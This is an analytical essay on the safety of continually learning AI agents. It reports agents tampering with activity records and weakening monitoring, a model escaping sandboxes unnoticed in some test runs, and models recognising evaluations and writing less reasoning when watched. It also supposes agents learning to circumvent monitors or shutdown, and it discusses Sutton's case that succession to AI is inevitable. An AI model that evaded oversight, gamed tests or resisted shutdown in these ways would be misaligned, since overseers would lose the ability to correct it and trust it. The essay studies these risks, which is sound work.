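- When researchers told them to, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. They still found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.
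- In a simulated test, models tried to get out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

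Astra had already caused a dispute in September, after a news report that its new architecture might make its reasoning harder to monitor. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, according to Hashim. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward models that cannot be monitored, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Pachocki had co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to measure how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and to publish the results. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, that developers must try to keep models' reasoning visible.

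Reading agents' reasoning was still useful for overseeing them in 2026. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, according to 凤凰网科技, and the evaluator METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

An agent trained from scratch, as Ineffable plans, might not reason in words that developers can read, because it may never learn a human language. A planner like MuZero does list possible actions with a predicted reward for each, so developers could see that it predicts a high reward for sending a particular message. But they might not be able to tell whether it predicts that the message will help the user or frighten her, because nothing requires its hidden states to match human concepts.

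### Testing an agent that keeps learning

Oversight also includes auditing a model before release and investigating incidents afterwards, as AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains. Both are harder if the agent's weights change while it works.

Suppose developers simulate 3,000 independent days of the health assistant's work and see no dangerous action. If such actions occurred on one day in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower, at least for the version they tested and for days like those they simulated.

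That night the assistant learns from its user and its weights change. Developers could limit how much its behaviour changes. Let p be the daily chance of a dangerous action before the update, n the number of decisions a day, and δ the largest share of decisions on which the old and new versions would differ in any given situation. Then

daily chance after the update ≤ p + nδ

With p at 0.1%, 20 decisions a day and a δ of one in 1,000, the limit is 2.1%, and after 30 such updates it is about 60%. This is the worst case, in which every change makes the assistant more dangerous, and it would rarely happen in real learning. But if δ were small enough to keep the original test informative for a year, the assistant would be almost unable to learn.

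Developers could instead repeat the test after each update. That is practical for a product like Cursor Tab, whose users all share one model. But if a million users each had an assistant that learned separately, as Javed wants, testing each one for 3,000 simulated days would mean running three billion simulated days every night. Developers would have to test a sample, or look for assistants whose behaviour had changed unusually fast.

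Developers would also have to keep tests out of the assistant's experience, because an assistant that learns from a test may learn how to pass tests. They can avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it. They can also save old versions and restore one if something goes wrong, although the assistant would lose everything it had learned since then, including what was useful to the user.

Investigators would also need those saved versions, because the version that gave harmful advice on Monday may no longer exist by Friday. Streaming algorithms discard each step after learning from it, so there would be no record of what taught the assistant to give that advice unless developers kept one separately.

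Sutton also told Patel in their interview that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then merge what they learned into one mind. He warned that the new material could contain viruses or hidden goals and that, as the AI, you could "lose your mind this way". People who had audited the original agent would know little about the merged one.

The science of measuring AI risk is immature even for models with fixed weights. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game the test. Cotra also considers it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months, and Silver and Sutton want an agent to learn for years.

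Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety. Developers could similarly pause a deployed agent's learning while they test it. For example, they could let it learn for a week, test a copy, and release the new version only if the copy passes. The agent would adapt less immediately than Silver and Sutton want, but it would still adapt much more than a model whose weights never change.

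### Does adaptation make an agent safer?

Silver and Sutton count an agent's ability to adapt, both to a changing world and to people's distress, as a safety benefit. How the agent uses this ability depends on its goals. An assistant that can recognise distress could respond by changing its advice, or it could learn which users give in most easily, much as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to recognise gullible users.

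Silver and Sutton also expect an agent to learn to "circumvent malfunctioning hardware". If a wristband fails, the health assistant should find another way to measure sleep. But a monitor that blocks the assistant's messages, or a user who switches the assistant off, also interrupts its work. Unless the agent has a reason to treat these differently from a fault, it could use the same skill to get around them. Developers would need to test for this specifically, because an agent that is good at recovering from faults will look reliable in most other tests.

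### Physical experiments as a brake

Silver and Sutton suggest that physical experience may slow AI self-improvement. A new drug still needs trials on real people, however quickly an AI designs it. The size of this effect depends on how much of a project consists of waiting for results:

total time = waiting time + other work / s

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them spent waiting for trial results. If AI does everything else 100 times faster, the project still takes just over seven years. With the same speedup, a ten-year software project that includes only a tenth of a year of waiting for results would finish in about ten weeks, roughly 50 times faster.

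AI research is much more like the software project. A better learning algorithm comes from mathematics, code and experiments on computers. These experiments also take time, but developers can shorten many of them by using more chips, whereas more chips don't make a drug act faster in a patient.

Waiting for results in the physical world slows an agent less when it needs many quick results than when each result takes a long time, because it can run many trials at once. A company with many users could test a bedtime reminder in one night, but it would have to wait years to learn whether better sleep prevented heart disease.

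The brake therefore mainly slows progress in fields like medicine. It does little to prevent an AI from becoming much better at programming or at designing other AIs. Silver's own company also plans to train its agents in simulations, which can run faster than real time and so avoid much of the delay.

### Watching agents in a simulation

Silver has proposed using those simulations for safety. In an April 2026 WIRED article, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he said researchers could see how an agent behaves towards others, including less intelligent ones. Ravi Mhatre, a partner at the investment firm Lightspeed, told the magazine Silver's approach might produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. But if Byrnes is right, such an agent wouldn't inherit people's kindness.

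The plan has advantages. Nobody gets hurt if an agent behaves badly in a simulation, and researchers can rerun the same situation many times. They could also use simulations to test Byrnes's prediction that an agent trained only on reward will be indifferent to others.

Good behaviour in the simulation is stronger evidence that an agent cares about others if an indifferent agent would be likely to behave badly there. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that an agent cares, and that a caring agent would always behave well. If an indifferent agent would behave well only 10% of the time, good behaviour raises the chance that the agent cares to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If an indifferent agent would recognise the test and behave well 95% of the time, good behaviour raises that chance to only about 51%.

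Language models increasingly recognise tests. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. Thinking about a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently because of it, but OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from tools can reveal a test.

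An agent raised entirely in a simulation might not have this problem at first. It would never have read about AI safety tests and would have no reason to suspect that a world existed outside the simulation, so its behavior might be more informative than a language model's. That advantage would fade once the agent learned about people and began to work for them, since it could then compare the two worlds.

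An agent that behaves well in a simulation could also behave badly in the real world without having deceived anyone. It might treat weaker agents well because they are useful trading partners in its simulated world, then find that people are not useful to it. Sutton and Javed object that a simulation is always far smaller than the real world, and this applies to safety tests as much as to training. Silver's plan could reveal dangerous agents before anyone releases them, but good behaviour in a simulation would not be enough to show that an agent is safe.

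### Sutton on succession

Sutton is less concerned than most safety researchers about whether people will stay in control. He told Patel that he considers succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
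4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four premises. The last is the least secure, because intelligence is only one source of power and people will decide what resources to give the first such systems. The lack of a world government also doesn't rule out agreements on particular dangers. Even if succession is inevitable, the argument doesn't establish when it will happen or what the successors will be like. Sutton acknowledged that the outcome could be good or bad.

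He nevertheless encouraged people to think positively about it, because understanding intelligence would complete a project thousands of years old. He also described it as one of four great stages of the universe, which began with dust and stars, continued with planets and life, and is now producing designed beings. People and other animals can reproduce without understanding their own intelligence, but designers who understand an intelligence can change it. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud, or as alien and be horrified.

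Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human and people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that humanity's record is poor, so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and said he would want to know which kind was coming. He compared building AI to raising children, saying that parents shouldn't plan their children's careers but do try to give them good values.

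Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on. He thought people should concentrate on their own goals and families, and not feel entitled to control the future because they were here first. But he accepted that people try to teach children general principles. He also said that change should be voluntary.

Byrnes objects that Sutton leaves out the option of building AI that cares about people. The objection is strong because nothing in Sutton's four steps rules out building such AI. People don't need to agree on every value to prefer successors that would not harm them, and Sutton's comparison with offspring is more comforting if the offspring care about their parents. Sutton's own condition that change should be voluntary also requires that people understand what they are accepting and can refuse it.
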